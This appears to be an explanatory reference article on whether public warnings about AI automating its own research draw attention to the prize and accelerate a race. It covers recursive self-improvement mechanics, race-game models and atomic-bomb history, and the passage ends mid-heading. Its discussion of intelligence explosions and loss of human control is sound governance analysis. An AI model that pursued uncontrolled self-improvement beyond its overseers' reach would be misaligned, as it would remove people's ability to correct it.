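# Attention hazards of warning that AI could speed up its own development

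## What is an attention hazard, and which warnings about AI are accused of being one?

An attention hazard is a risk that someone creates by drawing attention to a potent idea or fact, even one that is already public. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Information Hazards* (2011), a catalogue of ways that true information can do harm. The term fits a dispute about artificial intelligence (AI). Since the 1960s, a number of writers and researchers have argued that AI systems could take over AI research and speed up AI's own development, perhaps beyond human control. Most of them want governments and companies to be careful. Critics answer that such warnings also draw attention to what this kind of AI could offer, and that states, firms and investors may then decide to pursue it.

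An article in Salon (2024) bluntly argues that the most vocal people warning of AI doom bear an outsized share of the blame for the race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work), and have hastened it more than the people who openly want to go faster. Some people who share the fear of doom make milder versions of this charge. *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities?*, a post on a forum where AI safety researchers write, suggests that engineers who hear about doom may join the race because they find the problem technically irresistible or think the race is inevitable, while funders may see a huge opportunity. Its author was not fully confident that the evidence was enough.

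### Data, ideas and attention

Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition requires only a risk. The research group Convergence Analysis points out in a summary of Bostrom's paper that an article about a plausibly dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if the technology later proves safe.

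The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen is a data hazard because a reader can work from it directly. An idea hazard is a general idea that can be dangerous without such detail. For example, the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to an idea or data that may already be published. Bostrom's example is a public debate about defence that dwells on viral attacks, and so signals to an enemy that viruses are a more promising weapon than explosives or chemicals.

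Bostrom explains that drawing attention to public information can do harm because it saves others the work of searching. There are countless ways to do damage and nobody has time to investigate them all, so an enemy who learns which few the experts fear most can skip most of the work. The same holds for people who wish nobody any harm. A minister with one research budget could in principle read every published paper, but in practice considers only the handful of possibilities that someone has presented. The idea of machines that design better machines has been in print since 1965, so a warning about it need not add any technical knowledge. The warning adds a judgement, from people who seem to know the subject, that this idea matters more than the thousands of others competing for the same budget.

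Bostrom points out that the better defenders identify their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions are to an attacker. Applied to AI, this means a rival can learn where to invest from a careful warning that names automated research as the decisive step, but not from a vague one ("AI may be dangerous"). Silence is not a simple remedy. Bostrom notes that clumsy attempts to suppress information often backfire, because secrecy suggests that the information is valuable. The memoir *Spycatcher*, which Bostrom calls rather dull, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

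The concept does not fit the AI case perfectly. Bostrom's example of an attention hazard involves an enemy who wants to do harm, while an AI company or a ministry of technology wants the benefits, and the danger comes from haste. This difference is a minor problem, because the general definition does not require ill will. A larger problem is that the definition covers only true information. If AI cannot speed up its own development very much, a warning that it will do so is not an information hazard in Bostrom's sense, although it could still set off a race.

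### How AI could speed up its own development

AI R&D automation means AI systems doing the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. Some of this already happens. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that the company's Claude models had written more than 80% of the code it was adding to its codebase as of May. By August, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), AI systems were completing 26% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March.

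The feared loop runs as follows.

1. AI systems become able to do a growing share of research tasks, such as writing code, running experiments and choosing the next experiment.
2. Developers run many copies at once, so the effective workforce (human researchers plus their machine equivalents) grows. Only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today, and GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of the paper by Chan and colleagues, puts the possible addition at the equivalent of millions.
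3. The larger workforce finds better algorithms, training data and methods, and with them produces AI systems that are more capable and cheaper to run.
4. Developers put the new systems to work on research almost at once. The same chips now support more and better researchers, and the cycle starts again.

This loop is called recursive self-improvement. Anthropic uses the phrase only for the loop's most extreme form, in which a system designs its own successor with no human help. It says that nobody has built such a system and that doing so is not inevitable. If the loop became strong enough to compress years of AI advances into months or less, the result would be an intelligence explosion. This is expected to produce superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Most of the recent analysis concerns software alone, because new chips require factories that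 take years to build, while a better program can be used for further AI research the same day.

A feedback loop of this kind does not necessarily lead to runaway growth. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that AI that is better at general tasks may not help with the tasks that hold research back, and that more research output may not yield better AI. Even if both links hold, feedback alone does not determine the rate of growth.

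Diminishing returns are the most studied friction. Each idea can be found only once, and the easy ones are found first, so later improvements take more effort. Economists use a number, r, to measure the returns to research effort. If doubling the total research done so far more than doubles the supply of automated research labour, r is above 1, and progress accelerates because each round of gains more than makes up for the extra effort the next one needs. If r is below 1, the gains are too small to do this and progress fades. Chan and colleagues cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, so a year's worth of today's progress would take about five weeks.

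Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, splits r in two. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all; efficiency is the research output per unit of compute (the field's word for computing power) on the tasks it can do. Neither makes up for the other. A million cheap copies that cannot do certain tasks must wait for the humans who can, and a system that can do nearly everything but is expensive to run spreads a fixed stock of chips too thinly. In symbols, the two returns are

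efficiency: r_E = λη / β

capability: r_C = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

Here β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much parallel effort adds up, with values below 1 meaning that researchers partly duplicate one another's work. When the level of AI technology rises by 1%, each unit of compute supplies η% more research labour, and the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks by μ%. σ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how well more of one kind of research work can make up for a shortage of another. An explosion requires both returns to exceed 1.

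Tadepalli uses recent data to estimate capability returns at 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22, and efficiency returns at 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The efficiency estimate is just above the threshold. In simulations that draw each input from its range of uncertainty, the loop sustains itself 49% of the time. The model counts only the compute that runs automated researchers and omits the compute used for experiments and training, so the 49% is not an estimate of the overall odds.

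Those omissions are serious because researchers need compute to test ideas, and a workforce of millions might have to wait for the same chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on four developers from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether extra research labour can replace scarce compute, but their two models gave conflicting results. Much depends on whether useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues report that the limited data suggest software alone cannot produce an explosion if they must, but that it might if small experiments predict what works at large scale. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* is optimistic about speed, giving a good chance that the shortage would limit progress only in the late stages.

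Another constraint is that training a frontier model can take three months or more, however many researchers are waiting for the result. But developers can also improve an existing model repeatedly without training a new one from scratch. Human review can also slow development, as it did at Anthropic once Claude was producing so much code that reviewing it became a bottleneck.

On this evidence, an intelligence explosion is a real possibility, but nobody knows precisely how likely it is. A possibility is enough for Bostrom's concept of an attention hazard, which requires only a risk. But a warning that presents the explosion as nearly certain makes the reward for achieving one look more certain to readers than the research supports.

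### The warnings

The main warnings, in order, are these.

- In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine able to surpass people in every intellectual activity could also design better machines, and named the result an "intelligence explosion".
- From the early 2000s Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute in California, argued that the goals of the first mind able to improve itself might determine the future of all intelligence originating on Earth.
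- In 2014 Bostrom made the case at length in the book *Superintelligence*, which Brundage (2015) judged clearer and more rigorous than the earlier literature.
- In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published "Situational Awareness", a series of essays forecasting that automated AI research would soon lead to superintelligence.
- In 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published "AI 2027", a scenario forecast (a prediction written as a dated story of events) in which an AI company automates its own research.
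- In 2026 developers and scientists joined in, with Anthropic's publication in June and the September paper by Chan and colleagues, whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki.

The first of these warnings was also an argument for building the machine. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The danger appears as a condition in a passage that *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent* (Connolly, Althaus and Skipper) quotes in full. There, the machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. A hurried reader could miss that condition and remember only the promise.

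The later warnings put the danger first, but they were also meant to attract attention, as any warning is. In Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark explained why the company gave its warning, saying that the best course had always been to "socialize the concept" and give people a sense of what was coming. He wanted lawmakers to know about recursive self-improvement before they heard the phrase everywhere, but the same publicity also reaches investors and rival governments.

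Some critics complain of hype instead. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, described the big AI companies as jumping on a "hype train" in a post quoted by Scientific American. Someone who calls a warning hype doubts its content, while someone who calls it an attention hazard may believe it fully and wish that fewer people had heard it. Both complaints can still be about the same practical effect, since an exaggerated promise can attract money just as a true one can.

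### What would have to be true

The accusation amounts to a causal claim with three parts:

1. A warning reaches actors who would not otherwise have noticed the possibility.
2. It makes them want to build.
3. Their building speeds up the whole field.

All three conditions must hold. A company that was already automating its research learns nothing it can use from an essay on the subject, so the first condition fails. A minister who reads the essay and sends inspectors has noticed the possibility but doesn't want to build. An investor may be inspired to found a new laboratory, but if it only hires researchers away from existing laboratories and outbids them for chips, the field may move no faster. The claim concerns human readers, and the worry that AI models learn bad behaviour from reading such texts is separate.

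Each part requires comparing the actual world with one in which nobody gave the warning. The difference between the two is the warning's counterfactual effect, which is easy to overstate. Replies to *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities?* raised this objection. One commenter granted that Yudkowsky might have helped bring about OpenAI, but doubted that OpenAI's work was pivotal compared with what others would have done without it, since profit, power and status were motive enough once AGI looked feasible. Even if an actor would have noticed the possibility two years later anyway, the warning still gives them a two-year head start, and in a field where each advance may help produce the next, that could matter more than its length suggests.

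## Who acts on a warning that AI could speed up its own development?

Few of the people who read that AI could speed up its own development can do anything about it. Some of those few can build or fund AI, and others can restrain the people who do. The asymmetric-audience argument is based on a difference between these two groups. Those who build or fund AI can act at once, alone and for private gain, while those who would restrain them must first agree with one another. An investor who finds the warning exciting can invest the same week without anyone's permission, and keeps the profit if the bet pays off. A legislator who finds it frightening needs a majority for a new law, then a regulator able to enforce it, and then some assurance that other countries will follow.

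If the argument is right, a warning can persuade most of its readers to be careful and still speed AI up. Suppose a thousand readers conclude that nobody should build such a system, and three conclude that they had better build it first. The three will have more effect than the thousand if they bring money or talent that the field lacked and the thousand never organise. The three need not be reckless, since they may fully accept the warning but trust themselves more than the next company.

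### Why restraint needs agreement

Those who develop AI fastest get the rewards, while everyone shares the danger. According to an essay in TIME, whether Meta beats Microsoft may not matter much to most people, but researchers and investors chasing fame and fortune might care much more.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies this difference using an economic model of three competing labs. Each lab gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. In the model, the racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A shared limit on the computing power each lab may use for research would lengthen this to 69 months. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly, and the industry gets only part of the safety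 benefit. These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan takes the 18 months, along with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027".

The model also separates two reasons for racing, the wish to win and the neglect of harm to others. Removing the contest for the prize, while labs still ignore harm to others, closes more than 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, it closes 69%. These shares drop to 65% and 44% when Gan averages over the order in which the two causes are removed, so the contest's exact weight is uncertain. Gan also set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would put half their computing power into research, so the result partly depends on that choice. Still, if the prize is even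 half of what drives the race, a warning that makes the prize look bigger strengthens a powerful motive.

Even company heads who want to slow down describe themselves as stuck. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. An interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind if he would call for a pause that all his competitors were sure to join, and he answered "I think so". Dario Amodei of Anthropic also preferred that outcome but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In September, six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits, but Gan notes that it has no penalties and sets no limit on speed.

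### The friend who hears half the message

In *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* (2023), a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, imagines a warning about AI that backfires. You want to convince a friend that (a) AI could become enormously powerful within our lifetimes and (b) building it too quickly could be dangerous. The friend won't care about (b) without believing some version of (a), so you start with (a). But (a) is also easier to understand. The friend grasps it, decides that people or countries they like must have AI first, and rushes to help build it as fast as possible.

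The friend has adopted what Karnofsky calls the competition frame, in which the main question about advanced AI is who builds it first. You had hoped to convey the caution frame, in which the main danger is that someone builds it in haste and everyone loses. People in the two frames often want opposite things. Someone in the competition frame may favour more investment in their own country's AI and a tougher line towards its rivals. Someone in the caution frame would discourage governments and investors from investing heavily in AI research and try to build trust between the major powers.

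Karnofsky had described both frames two years earlier in *How to make the best of the most important century?* (2021), where he gave reasons to expect people to overrate competition. Beating the bad guys is more stirring than avoiding an impersonal disaster that ruins everyone, and people tend to be too sure who the good guys are. Speeding up a favoured country or company is also lucrative and exciting, while holding back seldom is. And fear of falling behind a frightening rival comes more naturally than fear of an AI system with its own goals, which sounds like science fiction to many people.

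He put serious weight on both frames, including the competition frame, and was unsure which was more useful. He also noted that a cautious person might favour haste now so that one country gains enough of a lead to take its time later. This complicates the story of the friend, because some people who start building after hearing a warning have fully understood it and drawn a different conclusion about strategy.

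Karnofsky was especially worried about people in and around governments, above all in national security. He saw their culture as preoccupied with staying ahead of other countries and much less interested in dangers to the whole world, their own country included. An official with this outlook can hear "AI is dangerous" and conclude that their country should build it first. JD Vance, the US vice-president, raised a similar worry in 2025, wondering whether China would pause if the United States did. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials in a race might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

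It is hard to tell how often the story comes true. Karnofsky wrote that he had seen something like it in several significant cases but should not give specific examples, so nobody else can check them. His explanation is still persuasive because it doesn't require listeners to be stupid or act in bad faith, only to take in one half of the message and miss the other, which is much harder to absorb.

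### A worked example with two rivals

A small model shows how much of the second half has to reach people. The model and its numbers were invented for this reference.

Two rivals compete for a prize worth V. Each chooses an amount of effort, x₁ or x₂, and each unit of effort costs 1. A rival's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. Disaster has probability k times total effort, and it costs each rival D. The first rival's expected payoff is therefore

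u₁ = V·x₁/(x₁ + x₂) − x₁ − k(x₁ + x₂)D

The three terms are the expected prize, the cost of effort and the expected loss from disaster. The rival keeps adding effort until one more unit brings in exactly what it costs. Setting the derivative with respect to x₁ to zero gives

V·x₂/(x₁ + x₂)² = 1 + kD

On the left is the extra expected prize from one more unit of effort. On the right is the price of that unit plus the expected damage it does to the rival who spends it. Because the rivals are alike, they choose the same effort x in equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing course alone. The left side then simplifies to V/(4x), and so

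x = V / (4(1 + kD))

The rivals' effort rises in proportion to the prize and falls as the perceived danger grows. Suppose that each unit of effort adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance of disaster, whatever the rivals believe. The table compares the situation before any warning with the situation after each of three warnings, all of which double the perceived prize.

| What the rivals believe | V | kD | Effort of each | Actual chance of disaster |
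|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning, no perceived danger | 100 | 0 | 25 | 10% |
| The prize is twice as big | 200 | 0 | 50 | 20% |
| The prize is twice as big and the danger is real | 200 | 1 | 25 | 10% |
| The prize is twice as big and the danger is grave | 200 | 3 | 12.5 | 5% |

A warning that conveys only the size of the prize doubles the effort and the risk. From the warning in the third row, the rivals also learn that every dollar they spend brings them a dollar of expected harm (kD = 1), but this only cancels out the effect of the bigger prize. For the warning to slow the rivals down, 1 + kD must grow by a larger factor than V does, so it is not enough for them to take some notice of the danger.

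Restraint is also difficult in the model. Two rivals who could bind each other would both choose the smallest effort that keeps them in the contest, because equal efforts of any size give them equal odds. A rival who holds back alone becomes less likely to win. With V = 100 and no perceived danger, if one rival cuts its effort from 25 to 4, the other does best by reducing its own to 16. The restraint does some good, since total effort drops from 50 to 20, but the rival who held back now wins only one time in five.

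### Newcomers and uneven readers

The most serious omission is that a warning may draw a newcomer into the race, whereas the model has both rivals in it from the start. Suppose the two incumbents understand that the danger is moderate (kD = 1), while a newcomer hears only that there is a prize of 200. Solving the same equations for three rivals gives an effort of 16 for each incumbent and 48 for the newcomer. Although the incumbents respond to the warning as intended, total effort rises from 50 to 80, and the chance of disaster rises from 10% to 16%. If the incumbents had instead understood the danger to be graver (kD = 3), they would have cut back enough to bring total effort, including the newcomer's, down to about 44.

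The formula also assumes that both rivals understand the warning equally well. If one takes in the grave danger while the other sees only the prize of 200, their efforts become 8 and 32. Total effort is lower than before the warning, but the rival who ignored the danger now wins four times in five. In this simple model the risk is the same whoever wins, but in reality the winner might matter if the less worried rival also takes fewer precautions.

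Published models treat precautions as a separate choice. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises the best known, from a 2016 paper on racing to a precipice by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In that model, rivals can cut safety to improve their chance of winning, which encourages the others to do the same. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) uses the same rule for winning as the worked example, but in its model a disaster also wipes out the prize. That gives the eventual winner more to lose, so the worked example's simple formula probably understates how much a believable danger would restrain the rivals.

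### When greater danger does not deter

A more fundamental objection is to the worked example's assumption that each unit of effort a rival holds back makes disaster a little less likely. A developer who expects somebody else to build the same system next month may not believe this. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything and each side is deciding whether to deploy first or wait. If a catastrophe would destroy leader and follower alike, the harm to each side is the same whether it deploys first or waits, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect the decision and only the prize does. Greater danger even widens the range of conditions in which both sides deploy at an expected loss.

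This is the worst case for a warning, because the part about danger has no effect even on readers who believe all of it. The result depends on the race already being under way. Tan contrasts it with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players first choose whether to race. In that model, mutual restraint becomes stable once the expected cost of disaster exceeds the advantage of being first. By this reasoning, a frightening warning can do more good while people are still deciding whether to compete. But that is also when outsiders are most likely to learn from it about a prize they had not noticed.

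Fudenberg and Koh reach a more hopeful result in a model of two firms that can watch each other. When the risk is low relative to the profits, each firm keeps going whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, each prefers to stop if and only if the other does. Convincing both firms of the danger therefore turns the contest into a coordination problem, which they can solve if each quickly sees the other stop and believes the other is rational. When trust is low, every equilibrium of the model ends in disaster. A warning might convince firms that the risk is high, but it doesn't help them verify what their rivals are doing.

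Some writers deny that racing is the rational response. The usual case for racing treats AI as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other side does, although both would be better off if neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this, arguing that the upside may be smaller than it looks and that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the premises behind a race are also reasons not to race. If superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, rivals have reason to attack the project before it succeeds. It would give such an advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is also when people are most likely to lose control of it. States that understood this would face a problem of trust, in which mutual restraint is both preferable and achievable.

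An official who followed this argument to the end would have no reason to race. The argument is therefore a good answer to the claim that warnings must lead to races, but it does less to address Karnofsky's worry about officials who stop partway. The claim that superintelligence would be decisive fits on a briefing slide, while explaining why nobody can safely use that advantage takes several more steps, each easier to doubt.

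### Talk of a race

Academics worried about this effect of words well before the recent warnings. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) assessed the risks of the race narrative as well as those of an actual race. The risks included incentives to cut corners on safety and governance, and a greater chance of conflict. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh recognised that the rhetoric partly reflected real changes, such as competition for scarce researchers and China's ambition to lead in AI, and they looked for ways to describe the rush towards powerful AI that would encourage collaboration.

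Others shared this concern. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) observes that a race makes precautions and cooperation less likely "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality". In *Killer Apps* (2019), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, said the emerging story of an AI arms race was mistaken about the risks and created new ones. Karnofsky recommended this piece as an attempt to persuade policymakers that superiority and security are different.

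These writers had in mind nationalist and commercial rhetoric about winning, which differs from a warning that AI might escape human control. But both present AI as a source of enormous power, and critics have blamed such warnings too. *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, an editorial on the AI Now Institute's website, argues that the spectre of AI as an all-powerful machine makes nations compete to develop and control it. It adds that this helps technology companies by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation.

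The two kinds of message combined in Washington. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), after ChatGPT's release in 2022 it became popular in US policy circles to think that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got there first would gain lasting dominance. People who fear an intelligence explosion have long argued for versions of all three ideas. Together with the existing rivalry with China, these ideas led to a strategy of reaching AGI first and using chip export controls to hold China back. This looks like the friend's mistake made by a government, except that the policy, though framed as competition, also aimed to slow one of the competitors.

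The same article weakens any simple case against the people who gave the warnings. It describes companies promoting the race for reasons such as avoiding regulation and winning defence contracts. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI tried to persuade US intelligence officials that his company should get billions of dollars of public money, warning them that China already had an "AGI Manhattan Project" under way. One of the officials later decided that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg cited the threat of Chinese competitors when he argued before the Senate against restrictions on facial recognition. A government that hears this for years from firms with money at stake may come to see AI as a race without ever reading about an intelligence explosion.

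China's own plans do not clearly show that it is racing towards AGI. Transformer reports that the country's main AI strategy never mentions AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy, although its latest five-year plan refers cautiously to exploring paths towards general AI. Some years after the 2018 paper, Ó hÉigeartaigh called the race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. If a country believes its rival is racing, it will start racing too, and the rival will then have a real reason to race.

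Criticism of race rhetoric seems to have done little to stop it. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* shared the best-paper award at a 2018 conference on AI, ethics and society. But in *Yellow Techno-Peril*, McInerney (2024) found that talk of an arms race between the United States and China had grown more prominent over the previous five years despite such warnings. In June 2026 the Bennett School (2026) in Cambridge was still publishing essays against the idea of AI as a zero-sum contest. This slightly supports Karnofsky's view that the competition frame prevails by default.

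### The cost of silence

Karnofsky's remedy was to choose and explain the messages better, rather than to keep quiet. He acknowledged the argument that efforts to raise awareness had so far done more harm than good by increasing investment in AI, but disagreed with it. In a footnote to the 2023 Cold Takes post, he imagined that a world without any of those efforts might have more time before dangerous AI arrived, but would have almost no awareness of the major risks and no community working on them. He thought that world would be worse off on balance.

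The reply is that ten more years are worth little unless people use them to learn how to control advanced AI, and people seldom work on a problem they have never heard of. Karnofsky returned to this point in a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He said a slowdown ten or twenty years ago would have postponed the risk without much happening in the meantime. He valued one far more in 2025 because there was now a long list of useful safety work to do. By the same reasoning, a warning that hastened AI by a year did less harm in 2010 than it would today, and an early warning also did more to create the field that could use the time. No data can settle this, because we can't observe what would have happened without the warnings. But anyone who blames the early warnings for the race should also count the safety researchers who joined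 the field because of them.

### Rivals who would race anyway

In the same interview, Karnofsky said that too many of the actors involved do not believe in the risks or do not care about them. He therefore thought that almost nothing was explained by the view, common in AI safety, that every developer would like to slow down and hurries only because the others do. If Anthropic dropped out, he said, the others would be delighted, because their chances of winning and of hiring ambitious staff would improve. He expected only a slight slowdown even if everyone who shared his fears left the industry.

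Karnofsky had an interest in this conclusion. As he disclosed, he had joined Anthropic earlier that year and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, and his argument removes a moral objection to working there. The remarks by Hassabis and Dario Amodei in January 2026 do not fit his conclusion well, and neither does the AI researcher David Krueger's testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, recorded on openparliament.ca. Krueger described developers as desperate, scared of what they were a few years from building, and hoping that something would defuse the race, though he also mentioned their desire to make tons of money. Karnofsky and Krueger may both be right about different people, and a race can continue with only two or three determined entrants.

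If most developers would race regardless, as Karnofsky argued, a warning did not cause them to race. Karnofsky added that people worried about safety were often the first to notice what AI could do, but that others noticed soon after. If so, any head start from a warning would be short.

Yet if a warning cannot make such developers more reckless, it also cannot make them more careful. Karnofsky told his interviewer that he constantly calls the situation terrifying and says that development would probably pause if everyone shared his views. "It doesn't seem to have much effect," he said. In the worked example, a developer who dismisses the risk corresponds to a rival whose kD stays at zero whatever anyone says. Only the part of a warning about the prize can still influence such a rival.

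The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that if one company had slowed down around 2019 to 2021, others might have followed, because the field still had only a few leading companies and the people running them were all anxious about AGI. Karnofsky agreed that this was "directionally true", and said that if worried people had withdrawn ten years earlier, they would have slowed AI by more, though still only moderately. If Wiblin is right, warnings had the most influence on the course of AI, whether good or bad, when a handful of founders and funders were deciding whether to begin.

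## What happened after warnings about other dangerous technologies?

Older technologies offer a partial test of these arguments, because letters and files survive from the years when a few people were deciding whether to build them. But historians tend to remember the warnings that had consequences, and nobody has counted the ones that everyone ignored. The famous cases can therefore show how a warning leads to building or to restraint, but not how often it does.

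### The Einstein–Szilard letter

In 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to the United States, feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. He and Albert Einstein drafted a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, which Einstein signed. According to the US Department of Energy's *August 2, 1939*, they wrote that research on nuclear chain reactions might lead to powerful bombs, that Germany had stopped selling uranium, and that German physicists were studying it. An economist close to Roosevelt delivered the letter in October. Roosevelt set up a Uranium Committee and, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), provided $6,000 for research.

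The idea of a nuclear chain reaction, in which each splitting atom sets off others, was already public by the time Szilard went to Einstein. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) describes how Szilard had spent the spring trying to keep physicists quiet about it, but a French team published anyway, in March and April. On 29 April the New York Times carried an article on the possibility of large fission explosions, and on the same day German officials held a secret meeting that led directly to a project in their war office.

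Historians disagree about how much Einstein's letter to Roosevelt mattered. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says it was undoubtedly vital, and Stoff, in *The "Einstein Letter"*, calls it a tipping point in history. Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, thinks the United States might have built the bomb at about the same time without it. Roosevelt had already heard about fission from others, and by early 1941 his uranium committee had decided that a bomb was possible in theory but unlikely to be built soon.

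The push came from Britain, where two refugee physicists, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, had realised how little uranium a bomb might need. A government panel, the MAUD Committee, reported in July 1941 that a bomb small enough for existing aircraft could be ready in about two years. According to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, this report helped the American effort "turn the corner" because it contained specific plans from scientists whom Roosevelt and his advisers trusted. Even so, the head of the Uranium Committee filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian working on the British project, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had responded. He alerted the physicist Ernest Lawrence, and senior science administrators soon took the work away from the Uranium Committee.

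The spending supports Wellerstein's view. Ord calculates that the United States spent about $15 million on the bomb before September 1942 and about $1.8 billion in the three years after. The letter's main result was a committee that failed to act on the decisive report, so it is hard to call the letter vital. Wellerstein adds that the government encouraged the legend after the war by including copies of the letter in its official account of the bomb, since few people would question a weapon that a famous pacifist had thought necessary.

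For AI, the MAUD report is a more worrying precedent than Einstein's letter. The report gave a credible plan for a bomb, with a date, and helped to secure the Manhattan Project's huge budget, whereas a general alarm from the world's best-known scientist had brought in only a few thousand dollars. A forecast that sets out the steps by which AI will automate research looks more like the report than the letter. But other physicists could check the report's calculations, and nobody can yet calculate when, or whether, automated research will produce an intelligence explosion.

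The letter is also a poor example of a warning that backfired. Einstein and Szilard wanted the American government to support the research, and it did. They were wrong about Germany, which never came close to a bomb. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour* quotes Einstein as later saying that he would "have never lifted a finger" had he known. By then the project had continued after the threat that justified it had ended, and it later became the model for proposals of a "Manhattan Project" for AGI.

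### Flyorov and the silent journals

In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist serving as an air force lieutenant, looked for new Western articles on uranium and found none. He concluded, correctly, that other countries were keeping the work secret because they were building a bomb. According to *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, an encyclopedia biography, he wrote to leading scientists and officials and eventually to Stalin. Ord doubts that the United States could realistically have hidden its project without leaving this clue, so the episode illustrates Bostrom's point that secrecy can reveal an idea's value, even when the secrecy is not clumsy.

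Flyorov's letter may have changed little by itself. A 1995 review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books says the letter's effect is unclear, because Soviet intelligence had also obtained a copy of the MAUD report. The Carnegie Corporation of New York's 1995 summary of the book dates the first confirmation of Britain's decision to build a bomb to September 1941, about seven months before Flyorov wrote to Stalin. Soviet physicists already knew the idea, having worked out the conditions for a chain reaction in 1940. Flyorov and the spies added the news that others were taking it seriously.

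Stalin's first response was modest. In September 1942, with German armies deep inside the country, his government ordered scientists to resume uranium research and report on whether a bomb was possible. The resulting laboratory had a staff of 100 in 1944, including support workers, according to *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025). According to Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, Stalin turned the project into a high-priority industrial effort only after Hiroshima. The first Soviet bomb exploded four years later.

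Ord attributes such delays to the risk that a government could spend heavily on a bomb and get nothing if the money ran out too soon. Knowing that a bomb was feasible made the investment much less risky. Letters and stolen reports made a bomb seem more feasible to Stalin, but an actual explosion removed his doubt.

Silence did protect some details. Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish his work showing that graphite could be used in a reactor. German physicists had rejected graphite because of a faulty measurement, and they never found the error, so they remained dependent on scarce heavy water. Soviet physicists overlooked a 1940 American paper on neptunium, an element that is a step towards plutonium, even though it had appeared in a prominent journal. In an almost pure case of an attention hazard, they found the paper three years later, after spies had told them that plutonium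 mattered.

A later attempt at secrecy drew attention to the information it was meant to hide. In August 1945 the US government published the Smyth Report, an official account of the atomic bomb that left out certain secrets. The first release accidentally included a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which by-products of fission stop the chain reaction, and officials removed it from the second. Soviet readers compared the two versions sentence by sentence and learned from the deletion that the problem was important.

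### Al-Qaeda and the sugar bag

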